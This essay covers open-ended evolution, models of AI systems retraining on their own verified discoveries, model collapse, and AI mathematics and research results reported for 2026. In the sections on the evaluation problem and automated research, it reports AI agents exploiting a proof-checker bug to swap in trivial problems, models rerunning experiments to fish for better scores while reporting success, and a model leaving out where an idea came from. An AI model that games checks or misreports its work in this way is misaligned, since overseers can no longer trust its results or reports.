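Evolution on Earth has no goal, and artificial life researchers hoped to reproduce its inventiveness by leaving goals out of their programs. In Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray started in 1990, short programs copied themselves inside a computer's memory and competed for space and processor time. Ray wrote the first program, which had 80 instructions, and copying errors produced new variants. Parasites with 45 instructions soon appeared, which reproduced by running their neighbours' copying code. Hosts then evolved resistance to the parasites,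 and other programs evolved to exploit the parasites. Ray had designed none of these, but after the early burst the runs produced only minor variations.

Avida, a system begun in 1993, gives programs extra processor time if they perform certain logical operations. In 2003 Richard Lenski and colleagues used it to study how complex abilities arise. The hardest operation evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler operations were also rewarded, but in none of 50 when it was the only one rewarded. This is strong evidence that simpler abilities help complex ones evolve, but the experimenters had supplied the rewards for the simpler ones. Once programs can perform every rewarded operation, they have little left to gain except efficiency.

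Researchers have blamed such plateaus on small populations, short runs and worlds that are too simple. In 2014, Lisa Soros and Stanley proposed four requirements for open-ended evolution, which Hughes and colleagues summarize. Organisms must meet some minimum standard before they reproduce, new organisms must create new ways of meeting it, organisms must themselves determine how they interact with the world, and the way the system encodes them must not limit their complexity. Avida largely fails the second requirement because its list of rewards is fixed. In Tierra, parasites created an opportunity for programs that exploited them, but this chain of new opportunities soon ended.

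To measure whether evolution is still producing useful novelty, Mark Bedau, Emile Snyder and Norman Packard gave each species a counter that rises for as long as it survives. They then followed three quantities:

- diversity, the number of species present;
- mean cumulative activity, the average of their counters;
- new activity, the contribution of species whose counters have just passed a threshold.

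If three species have counters of 2, 5 and 11, diversity is 3 and mean cumulative activity is 6. The threshold screens out species that survive by luck. The researchers set it by running a shadow version of the same world, in which survival was random, and looking at how high the counters rose.

A 1998 classification divides evolving systems into three classes. The first shows no new activity. The second keeps producing new activity, but its diversity and mean activity stay bounded. In the third, the unbounded class, new activity continues and diversity, mean activity or both keep growing. The fossil record fell into the unbounded class, while Echo, an artificial ecosystem designed by John Holland, was bounded. Alastair Channon later reported that his simulated world, Geb, passed the test for unbounded evolution. Few researchers concluded that Geb had solved the problem of open-ended evolution,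 because the test measures how long something lasts, not how interesting it is.

### A model in which creativity never ends

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin, in *Proving Darwin* (2012), described an evolving system that provably never levels off. It has a single organism, a computer program that calculates one whole number and stops. The larger the number, the fitter the organism. A mutation is a randomly chosen program that takes the organism as input and outputs a new one. Each mutation program of K bits is chosen with probability 2^−K. If the new organism calculates a larger number, it replaces the old one.

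Naming large numbers with short programs takes ingenuity. Multiplication gives a bigger number than addition for the same length of program, and powers give a bigger one still. Let BB(N) be the largest number that any program of at most N bits can produce. No single program can calculate BB(N) for every N, since that would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Any method for naming large numbers can therefore be improved on.

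Chaitin compared how many mutations it takes to reach BB(N):

| Method | Order of growth | If N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search, with nothing carried over | 2^N | about 10^30 |
| Cumulative evolution | between N² and N³ | 10,000 to 1,000,000 |
| Direct design, choosing the best mutations in order | N | 100 |

The proof uses Ω, the probability that a random program eventually stops. If an organism outputs the number n, we can get a lower limit for Ω by running the first n programs for n steps each and adding up the probabilities of those that stop. One useful mutation, M_K, creates an organism that searches for a larger n that raises this limit by at least 2^−K. The search succeeds if the original limit plus 2^−K is below Ω, and otherwise runs forever.

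Trying M₁, M₂ and so on up to M_N brings the limit to within 2^−N of Ω. By the time the total reaches that limit, every program of up to N bits that ever stops must already have stopped, because one more would push the total above Ω. The organism's number is therefore about as large as BB(N). A designer needs N mutations for this. Random evolution has to wait for each one to turn up. Naming K takes only slightly more than log₂ K bits, so M_K turns up about once in somewhat more than K tries, and the waits for all K up to N add up to a little over N² tries. Other mutations do no harm in the meantime, because the organism's number never falls.

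The result depends on an oracle, an imaginary device that instantly determines whether a mutation or a new organism will run forever. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this. Much of the creativity also comes from the oracle, since each answer about M_K narrows the range in which Ω can lie, and no fixed program could generate all of that information. Chaitin's rates count mutations and ignore computing time, which would grow faster than any computable function of N. If a fixed time limit replaced the oracle, only finitely many programs could finish, and evolution would stop at the largest number any of them produced.

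## What happens when AI learns from its own discoveries

The Darwin Gödel Machine never retrained the language model inside its agents. Developers can also train a model on its own successful outputs, so that each discovery changes what the model tries next. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by learning from its own games. But the same feedback can make a system repeat its early successes, or learn from errors it has misclassified as discoveries.

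Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, give a mathematical model of this process. It repeats four steps:

1. A model generates a batch of candidates, such as proofs or molecules.
2. A verifier accepts or rejects each one.
3. The system adds the accepted candidates to a store.
4. Retraining on the store changes how likely the model is to generate each candidate in the next round.

Suppose 0.1% of the candidates a system generates are new and valid, 49.9% are valid but already in the store, and the other 50% are invalid. A batch of 10,000 then contains about 10 new valid candidates, and if the verifier accepts 80% of valid candidates, the system keeps about 8 of them. Each discovery is no longer new once it is stored, so discoveries become rarer unless retraining makes the system more likely to generate the valid candidates it hasn't yet found.

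### When the cycle finds everything

Suppose there are finitely many valid items to find, and the store contains nothing false at the start. Avestimehr and colleagues prove that the system will eventually find every item, with probability 1, if it meets four conditions:

| Condition | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| The system never loses a valid item from its store | It forgets discoveries |
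| Every undiscovered item keeps getting enough chances to appear | It stops exploring and misses some items for good |
| The verifier accepts each valid item with at least some fixed probability | It generates valid items but keeps rejecting them |
| The verifier never accepts an invalid item | False results build up in the store |

An item is almost certain to appear eventually even if its chance of appearing shrinks each round, as long as the chance doesn't shrink too fast. Suppose the chance is 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third, and so on. The probability that the item is still missing after three rounds is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, and it keeps falling towards zero. If the chances are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the item has a 50% probability of never appearing.

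Under the theorem, a verifier that rejects 90% of valid items only delays their discovery, but one that sometimes accepts invalid items leaves false results in the store.

The theorem gives no estimate of how long any of this takes. If there are infinitely many valid items, the system eventually finds any particular one, but it never finds them all. The model also treats discoveries as separate items in a set that exists from the start. Avestimehr and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out new measurements and changes in how scientists frame a problem.

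### How early successes crowd out alternatives

The second condition can fail because of retraining itself. Let Q_t(x) be the probability that the model generates candidate x in round t, and let B(x) be its probability under a base distribution that never changes, such as the original pretrained model. Each candidate also has a score s_t(x), which could be 1 if it is in the store and 0 if it isn't. In the version of retraining that Avestimehr and colleagues analyse, the next round's probabilities are

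Q_{t+1}(x) = Q_t(x)^ρ × B(x)^(1−ρ) × e^(γ s_t(x)) / Z_t

where ρ = 1/(1 + λ), γ = η/(1 + λ), and Z_t makes the probabilities add up to 1. A larger η reinforces stored items more strongly, and a larger λ pulls the model harder towards its base distribution. If λ is 0, then ρ is 1 and the base distribution drops out of the formula.

Suppose two valid and equally good ideas, X and Y, each start with a 50% chance. The model generates one candidate per round, and X happens to come first. If η is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) and there is no anchoring, each retraining doubles the odds in favour of X, which reach 1,024 to 1 after ten retrainings. Y's chance shrinks so quickly that it has a 42% probability of never appearing.

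If λ is 1 and the base distribution gives each idea 50%, each retraining takes the square root of the current odds and multiplies it by the square root of 2. The odds go from 1 to 1.41, 1.68 and 1.83, and never exceed 2. Y therefore always has at least a one in three chance of appearing, and the probability that it stays missing for another 20 rounds is below 0.03%.

*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, a 2026 paper on language models, describes a similar precaution. In each round, the developers fine-tune the original model on all the verified data so far, instead of continuing from the latest model.

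Anchoring also limits how much a system can improve. If the model starts at its base distribution and scores lie between 0 and 1, no candidate can become more than e^(η/λ) times as likely as at the start. In the example, this factor is 2. AlphaZero began with random play, which would almost never produce a whole expert game, so it could not have become strong if its designers had anchored it tightly to its starting point. Developers could move the anchor as the system improves, but that would bring back the risk of lock-in.

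Anchoring also doesn't add any idea that the system could never have generated. The formula multiplies probabilities, so a candidate that starts with zero probability stays at zero. A language model gives almost every text some probability, but this makes little practical difference. If a proof turns up once in 10^30 attempts, a system making a billion attempts a second would need about 30 trillion years to find it.

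Reaching such ideas requires a change in what the model can generate, which could come from mutation, new combinations or a person's suggestion. Avestimehr and colleagues calculate how much an expert could help when discoveries are rare. If the expert's guidance triples the share of candidates that are new and valid, and better review raises the share of those that the verifier accepts from 50% to 75%, the system makes 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 times as many discoveries.

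### How false results build up

In the earlier example, 0.1% of the system's output is new and valid, 49.9% is already known and 50% is invalid. If its verifier accepts every valid candidate and rejects 99.8% of invalid ones, then out of a million candidates it will pass all 1,000 that are new and valid, but also 1,000 of the 500,000 that are invalid. Half of what the system adds to its store will therefore be false.

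In general, if discoveries are rare, the ratio of false to true additions is about

δU / (rM)

where U is the invalid share of the output, M is the new valid share, δ is the probability that the verifier passes an invalid candidate, and r is the probability that it passes a valid one.

A fixed error rate therefore does more damage as the easy discoveries run out. If M falls to 0.01% and nothing else changes, a million candidates produce 100 true additions and still 1,000 false ones, so 91% of the additions are false. To make the true and false additions equal again, the verifier's error rate would have to fall from 0.2% to 0.02%. If halving the error rate takes twice the effort, each candidate would need ten times as much checking. Each discovery also takes ten times as many candidates, so it would need a hundred times as much checking as before.

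The store as a whole may stay mostly true for a long time, because it contains the early discoveries. But retraining can reinforce the false additions, just as it reinforced idea X, so the model generates more of them. Anchoring limits this effect but does not remove anything false from the store.

Checking twice would help a great deal if the two checks made unrelated mistakes. With each check passing 0.2% of invalid candidates, only 2 out of 500,000 would pass both. But if the checks share a flaw, a false result that exploits it will pass both.

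### Why each discovery costs more

Even with perfect checking, a growing share of a system's valid outputs repeat earlier ones. Avestimehr and colleagues assume that some valid items are much more likely to appear than others, and that the probability of the j-th most likely item is proportional to 1/j^α, where α is greater than 1. After S valid outputs, the j-th item has appeared about S/j^α times, ignoring constants. This number falls to 1 at j = S^(1/α), so the system has found most of the items up to that point. To make D discoveries, it therefore needs about D^α valid outputs. If a fixed share of its output is valid, the computation needed to generate candidates is also proportional to D^α.

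With α = 1.5, ten times as many discoveries cost about 32 times as much, so the average discovery costs about three times as much. At a constant yearly budget, the total number of discoveries after 100 years would be only about 22 times the number after the first year. Progress would keep slowing, but the total would grow without limit as long as there were infinitely many valid items.

If the budget grows exponentially, discoveries still grow exponentially, but more slowly. If the budget doubles every year, discoveries double every 18 months. If it grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate for effective compute, discoveries grow about 4.6-fold a year.

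Nobody has measured α for any science. Avestimehr and colleagues suggest values from 2 for elementary mathematics down to 1.05 for open problems, but only to illustrate the formula. At those values, ten times the discoveries would take 100 times as much effort in elementary mathematics and 11 times as much for open problems. Open problems can still be hard despite a low α, because even the most likely solution may take an enormous number of attempts to find.

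The law's main weakness is that it assumes a stable pattern of likely and unlikely items. A good new concept can break that pattern by making many difficult theorems easy to prove. An anchored system cannot benefit much from this, because its probabilities never move far from those of its base. It also keeps the base distribution's α, so it has the same diminishing returns.

### Model collapse

Related problems arise when developers train a model to imitate another model's output. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) is the best-known account. It defines model collapse as a process in which each generation of models pollutes the training data of the next. The models first lose information about rare cases. Later, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

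Models trained on other models' output can lose rare facts by chance alone. Suppose one text in 1,000 mentions a certain fact, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 texts to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact. If none does, the successor cannot learn it, and neither can any later model that trains only on the successor's output.

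Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it generate a new dataset of the same size, and fine-tuned the next generation on that. Without any original text, later generations became worse at predicting real text. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance declined only slightly.

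*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared adding AI-generated data to older training data with replacing the older data. The researchers trained a series of small language models on children's stories, and each model then wrote a new set of stories. Errors grew with each generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the benefit of keeping the starting data did not depend on people having written it.

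They also proved a version of this result for simple linear models. If each generation's new data replace an equal amount of old data, each generation adds the same error, so the total grows like 1 + 1 + 1 + ... If each new synthetic dataset is larger than the last but still replaces the old data, the total error grows like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which increases slowly but without limit. If all the data are kept, the total grows at most like 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., which never exceeds 1.65.

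Keeping old data didn't fully protect models that generated pictures of faces. Their errors still rose, though much more slowly, and they stopped producing details such as glasses.

Researchers still disagree in 2026 about how serious model collapse is, partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some researchers count any loss compared with training on real data as collapse, while others require errors to grow without limit. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving with more data. Such a plateau would not be collapse under some of the other definitions.

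*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable if models train only on synthetic data. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), the outcome of training on a mixture of real and synthetic data depends on how good the first model is, how much real data remains and how the dataset grows. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the worst predictions assume developers delete their old data, when in practice they keep adding to it. Meta, for example, trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion.

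This is a good reason to doubt that models will become useless, but Schaeffer and colleagues still regard the loss of rare cases as a real threat. That loss matters more for discovery than for everyday use, since a model can still write good ordinary text after losing the unusual ideas that a researcher would want. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) also points out that there is little direct evidence from the largest training runs.

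### What a verifier can add

Filtering can make harmful synthetic data useful. In an arithmetic experiment in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), a model trained on another model's unchecked answers did worse than the model that produced them, even with 50 times as much training data. When a perfect verifier selected the answers, accuracy nearly doubled. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites cases where a verified selection of synthetic data worked better than a full human-written dataset.

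Developers can also have a model search for better answers and then train it on them. Genewein and colleagues think this could produce training data slightly better than what the model usually writes, so a shortage of human text might slow AI progress without stopping it.

However, a flawed verifier limits how far this can go. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits, then repeatedly retrained it on its own images, keeping only those a verifier accepted. After 40 rounds, its digits looked about as good as those of a model trained on all 60,000 real images. But they proved, for linear models, that this process eventually converges on the knowledge built into the verifier. If the verifier is biased, early gains level off and may reverse.

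That result suggests that the cycle extracts knowledge from the verifier, which may limit what it can discover. The limit is much less severe when the verifier is a proof checker, because its few rules cover infinitely many theorems that nobody has proved yet.

Letting a model verify its own work is riskier. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, repeatedly fine-tuned coding models on programs the models had written. In some runs, fixed outside checks tested whether the programs compiled and met basic quality rules. In others, the model judged its own programs. Every approach left the models worse than when they started, though the outside checks kept the programs runnable and sometimes slowed the decline. The failure was clearest when the model voted yes or no on its own work, because its approval scores rose while the programs became less correct.

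These results don't show that outside checking fails in general, because the checks tested whether a program compiled, and a program can compile and still give the wrong answer. The main experiments also used a small model with 1.1 billion weights.

### The evaluation problem

Progress therefore depends heavily on whether somebody can build a good enough verifier. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem, and think AI progress could stall if tests don't improve as fast as the systems they measure.

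Formal mathematics has the best verifiers, because a proof checker such as Lean is fast, inexpensive to run and almost never wrong. But it guarantees only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not capture what the mathematician meant. The software can also have bugs. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organizers and staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

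With enough computing power, an AI system can find flaws in almost any automatic test. Software tests check only the cases somebody thought to include. Simulations of molecules are approximate and laboratory measurements are noisy, so a search through many candidates will tend to pick out some that score well only because of the errors.

Evaluating other results takes judgment, for example about whether a theory is illuminating or a research question is worth asking. For a new concept, the right test may not exist yet. Language models can judge these results, but they can favour work that resembles their own. People can judge the work of current systems, but they are slow and may be unable to assess work far beyond their own ability. Genewein and colleagues suggest having AI systems create tests for one another, or giving them open-ended goals such as scientific progress. Scientific progress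 is harder to fake than a test score, but feedback on it comes too rarely to guide training quickly.

Where checking is slow or expensive, faster generation adds little. If a candidate molecule costs $1 to generate and $99 to test, a budget of $10,000 covers 100 molecules. Making generation free would raise that to 101, while choosing candidates twice as likely to work would double the discoveries for the same money. And if a test has to wait for better instruments, as the test of Aristarchus's theory did, the AI has nothing reliable to learn from until they exist.

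## What AI systems have discovered so far

In September 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested to Deutsch a test for real knowledge creation. A future model, GPT-8, would pass if it worked out quantum gravity, the missing theory that would unite quantum mechanics with general relativity, and could explain how it did so and why it chose that problem. According to Windows Central, Altman added that the result might still look like ordinary language model output. Deutsch accepted the test. He cares about the model's story as well as the physics because he thinks we know that people are general intelligences "by telling their story", as The Decoder quotes him.

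A correct theory of quantum gravity would be strong evidence that a system can form new concepts, since physicists have tried for decades to build one from the concepts they have. The system's story of why it chose the problem would be much weaker evidence, because language models have learned from many scientists' accounts of what drew them to a problem and could write a similar one afterwards. A model might also choose quantum gravity because Altman has named it in public. It would also be hard to tell whether the theory was correct. Quantum effects of gravity become strong at energies around 10^15 times those of the largest particle collider, so experiments might not distinguish the theory from its rivals for a very long time.

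Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. By 1911 physicists had special relativity and mathematicians had the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts, and the right theory has to produce this figure without adjustable numbers. Success would show that a system can replace a basic concept (gravity as a force) with a new one (gravity as the curvature of space-time). The test is fairer than giving a model only the science before Newton, because Einstein got from what was known in 1911 to general relativity in four years.

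Failure would be weaker evidence, because far less text survives from before 1911 than goes into a current training set, and the model might simply be too weak. The wording of the question matters too. In 1911 Einstein already wanted a theory of gravity consistent with special relativity, and a researcher who puts that goal in the prompt has chosen the problem for the model.

No system has passed either test. What AI systems have done is solve many problems that people had already stated precisely.

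### Famous problems in mathematics

By the end of November 2026, AI had helped to solve two of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million award. The mathematician Alain Connes called the problems "totally inaccessible to computers" in 2000, according to Mint's *AI's mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*.

The run of results began in May, when OpenAI's model refuted an Erdős conjecture about distances. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and squashing the square into a diamond made of two equilateral triangles gives five. Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number grows only very slightly faster than n. The model found arrangements in which the number of pairs grows at least as fast as n raised to some fixed power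 above 1. The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July the mathematician Levent Alpöge, of Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to refute the Jacobian conjecture. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches small regions. Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured in 1939 that whenever a map defined by polynomials has a determinant that is a nonzero constant, some polynomial map undoes it. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has a determinant of 1 everywhere, and the map that sends (x, y) to (x − y², y) undoes it.

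A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions consists of three polynomials whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant, and two different points that they send to the same place. Anyone with a computer algebra program can check these conditions. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is quick to verify, but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. Finding it took skill, but the criteria for a counterexample had been fixed since 1939.

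AI first resolved a Millennium problem in September, when OpenAI's agents resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem. This version asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down by producing infinite values while a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The work took 88 hours, according to Mint. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted their own papers on closely related equations the same day, which suggests that the problem was ready to be solved. In November they announced a stronger solution. Between those dates, OpenAI released 706 results at once, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

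### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on one line, which amounts to saying that the prime numbers are spread as evenly as they could be. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and a smooth formula called the logarithmic integral estimates that number with an error of only 38,263. If Riemann was right, the error at a trillion cannot exceed about 1.1 million, and however far one counts, the error stays within a limit that grows roughly as the square root of the number reached.

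Anthropic first asked Claude to try the problem by itself. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that in August 2026 an internal version failed to prove the hypothesis but raised a lower bound in a closely related question about the zeros from 41.6% to 67.2%. Claude offered to write up this unplanned result as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Anthropic described the work as extending mathematicians' existing ideas and did not expect its techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

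The proof that Alpöge released on 20 November took a different route, which he had a large part in choosing. It started from an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a simpler setting, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. To show that certain equations have few solutions, Stepanov constructed a function that is zero many times over at every solution. If the function has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, and each solution accounts for ten of them, there can be no more than 100 solutions.

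Derivatives reveal repeated zeros. For example, (x − 3)² has a repeated zero at x = 3, and its derivative, 2(x − 3), is also zero there. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so mathematicians could not apply the argument to them directly.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints Alpöge's account of how they got round this. Alpöge was trying to combine two ideas that already worked in a simplified problem, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real one. There they replaced repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, an established way of turning one kind of highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, which is a million lifts if X is a trillion. Alpöge says Claude made tens of such contributions and "far outpaced me" near the end. His timeline begins with a result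 on Stepanov's method that OpenAI had announced on 6 October, so the work also drew on a rival company's discovery.

Whether Claude needed a mathematician's guidance is unclear. It failed alone in August and succeeded with Alpöge in November, but the OpenAI result came between the two attempts, and nobody has tried the same model on the problem with and without guidance.

The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is 17 million lines long, and checking it took a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after confirming four things. First, the formal statement in Lean's standard library correctly expresses the hypothesis. Second, the code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed by compiling it themselves. Third, two independent tools were used to confirm that the code proves that statement and not a similar one. Fourth, several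 separately written checkers accept every step. Two of these checkers come with proofs that they cannot accept a false argument, which guards against the kind of software bug that AI agents have exploited before. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one of the independent checkers finished in under 28 minutes.

Understanding the proof will take much longer. In Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes a machine-written draft of more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost seven years to read at 100 pages a day. He admits he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". Omni's *AI-chefen* reports that Andrew Granville, a number theorist in Montreal, called the summary messy and thought Alpöge should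 have explained the proof better before releasing it.

Alpöge expected others to simplify the argument quickly, and they seem to have begun. A 76,000-line version, less than 0.5% of the original length, appeared on 25 November and passed the checks that Michael Rubinstein describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

Nobody can yet say whether the proof contains a new concept. Understanding AI quotes Tao as saying in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between previously unlinked areas. Alpöge mostly describes a connection, between Stepanov's method and theta lifts, but he also mentions new ideas from Fourier analysis in the toy problem. In their statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to work that will explain the proof's new ideas, so they expect to find some.

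### Research without a fixed score

A proof checker can verify exactly when a system has succeeded. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research that has no such check. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished AI papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use, graphics processors for experiments and access to the web. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how a model that makes predictions from tables could detect that its data had changed. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

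The agents reviewed the literature and handled all the engineering, including repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Even their hypotheses resembled the authors' first ideas, and one reviewer scored originality 3 out of 4, the highest score either paper received on any criterion.

The agents failed mainly at criticism. They tested their most ambitious hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, got poor results and in both cases abandoned the hypotheses within about ten hours. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. If an experiment has only a 20% chance of detecting a real effect, a negative result is weak evidence that the effect doesn't exist. In Popper's terms, the agents treated poor results from weak tests as refutations and didn't criticize the tests.

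The agents also made poor use of criticism. Their own reviewing program rejected every draft over about fifteen rounds, often for the reasons the human experts later gave, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Current models may be able to recognize good research before they can produce it, but this result is weak evidence for that. All the drafts were bad, so, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, a program that rejects everything would have seemed just as accurate.

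Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written the submissions and had already answered the questions in their own way. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, some of the researchers also say they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI. GPT-5.6 Sol, running with different software, repeated one task and failed in nearly all the same ways, which makes the set-up a less likely cause. The researchers disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgment or got stuck on early beliefs.

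*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a scored test at the research group Epoch AI in which success requires a new idea. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training technique better than a strong existing one. The test compared their techniques with a recent human invention that neither had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous reading that ignores how much it slowed training. The model seems to have copied older methods to get this result. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement.

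Both models nevertheless reported success after repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best scores. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points too high, even if the method does nothing. Fable 5 described its reruns in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Kirgis and colleagues found no such misconduct in their agents, which had instead abandoned attractive claims for negative ones.

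The human method was probably in the newer models' training data. GPT-6 Astra scored highest among them by partly rebuilding that method, without mentioning where the idea came from, but it still fell short of the original. Having the idea was therefore not the only difficulty. This omission also matters for Altman's test, because a model's account of how it made a discovery may leave out the most important part, so someone would have to check it against the record of what the model did.

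### Rediscovering what people found

More encouraging results come from Station, a simulated research community that Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, adapted for questions with no score. Six agents, built on models from three companies, choose their own directions, run experiments and publish papers for one another. To keep the agents from drifting towards whatever is easiest to measure, Du and Chung added a supervisor that holds each agent to its research proposal for a minimum period. The agents must also periodically consider whether a human researcher would care about their work.

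Du and Chung took three conference papers that the organizers had selected for oral presentation and divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 parts. They then gave the agents each paper's question and materials, without its findings or access to the internet. They used a language model to assess how many of the parts the agents' final reports contained, and a blinded expert largely agreed with its assessments.

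| Question | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a game-playing network plan ahead? | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Do a language model's outputs have a simple hidden structure? | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| How do networks with memory represent time? | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

The ranges for AI Scientist-v2 come from running it with three different models. When Du and Chung removed the supervisor and the pauses for reflection from Station, its score on the first question fell to 57.9%. That was still far above the other systems' scores, so most of Station's advantage came from other parts of the design.

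The scores may be slightly inflated. The paper on planning dates from 2025, so the models may have seen it in training. Chung is also one of its authors, and Station did best on it. But AI Scientist-v2 used the same models and recovered less than a fifth of that paper's findings, so memory can't fully explain Station's score.

Station's failures are more informative than its successes. Its agents found that the game-playing network represents its future moves, but not that it plans both forwards from the present and backwards from the goal. On the third question, they often worked on improving the networks' memory, which gave them a clear number to improve, and rarely explained how some networks abruptly discard old information. One of the planning paper's authors rated 24 proposals that went beyond the paper's findings, and gave three quarters of them 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly because they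 pursued minor details.

Recovering 62.7% of what a paper reports is consistent with the rejections that Kirgis and colleagues describe. Station gets credit for each part it recovers, whereas a conference reviewer judges whether the parts together answer the research question, which often depends on deeper explanations.

Rediscovering known results can't show whether a system can go beyond what people have found, so Du and Chung also set two questions with no paper to serve as the answer. One was about subliminal learning, in which a model that likes cats passes that preference to another model through lists of numbers alone. The agents found that the transfer works best when the add-on that stores the second model's training is medium-sized, a result that human researchers had reported independently. The agents then restored the transfer for large add-ons by training only the network's early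 layers. Du and Chung know of no earlier report of this result, which is a modest discovery about a phenomenon that people had already identified.

In a much larger experiment from August to November 2026, 936 agents in human-run laboratories produced 936 studies, mostly about AI, within broad themes that people had set. According to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work*, 20% of the agents' studies introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of similar human papers. Left to themselves, the agents tended to study small models and minor variants of existing tests.

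The Russian-language *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) reports that two AI judges rated the agents' work higher than people's for experimental rigour (9.02 against 7.00 out of 10) and slightly lower for novelty (7.05 against 7.45). The rigour score is somewhat suspect, because in the same experiment reviewers who ran the code caught errors that reviewers who read only the text had missed.

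### Which kinds of creativity the record shows

Before any of these results, Deutsch saw "no sign" of an artificial person and called the AI systems of the time "obedient optimizers", according to Digital Trends' *the father of quantum computing believes AGI will be a person*. The mathematical results of 2026 can be read as supporting that view, because people chose the famous problems, some more than a century ago, and the systems worked towards a fixed criterion of success. When nobody supplied a criterion, agents chose worse questions than people do and gave up on good ideas too soon.

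The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, reads the Riemann proof as a sign of danger. He thinks the methods behind it should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. Deutsch could accept that AI will become very good at testable tasks and still deny that the systems think. The two readings differ on how much of discovery consists of testable problems, and on that question the experiments on open-ended research favour Deutsch for now.

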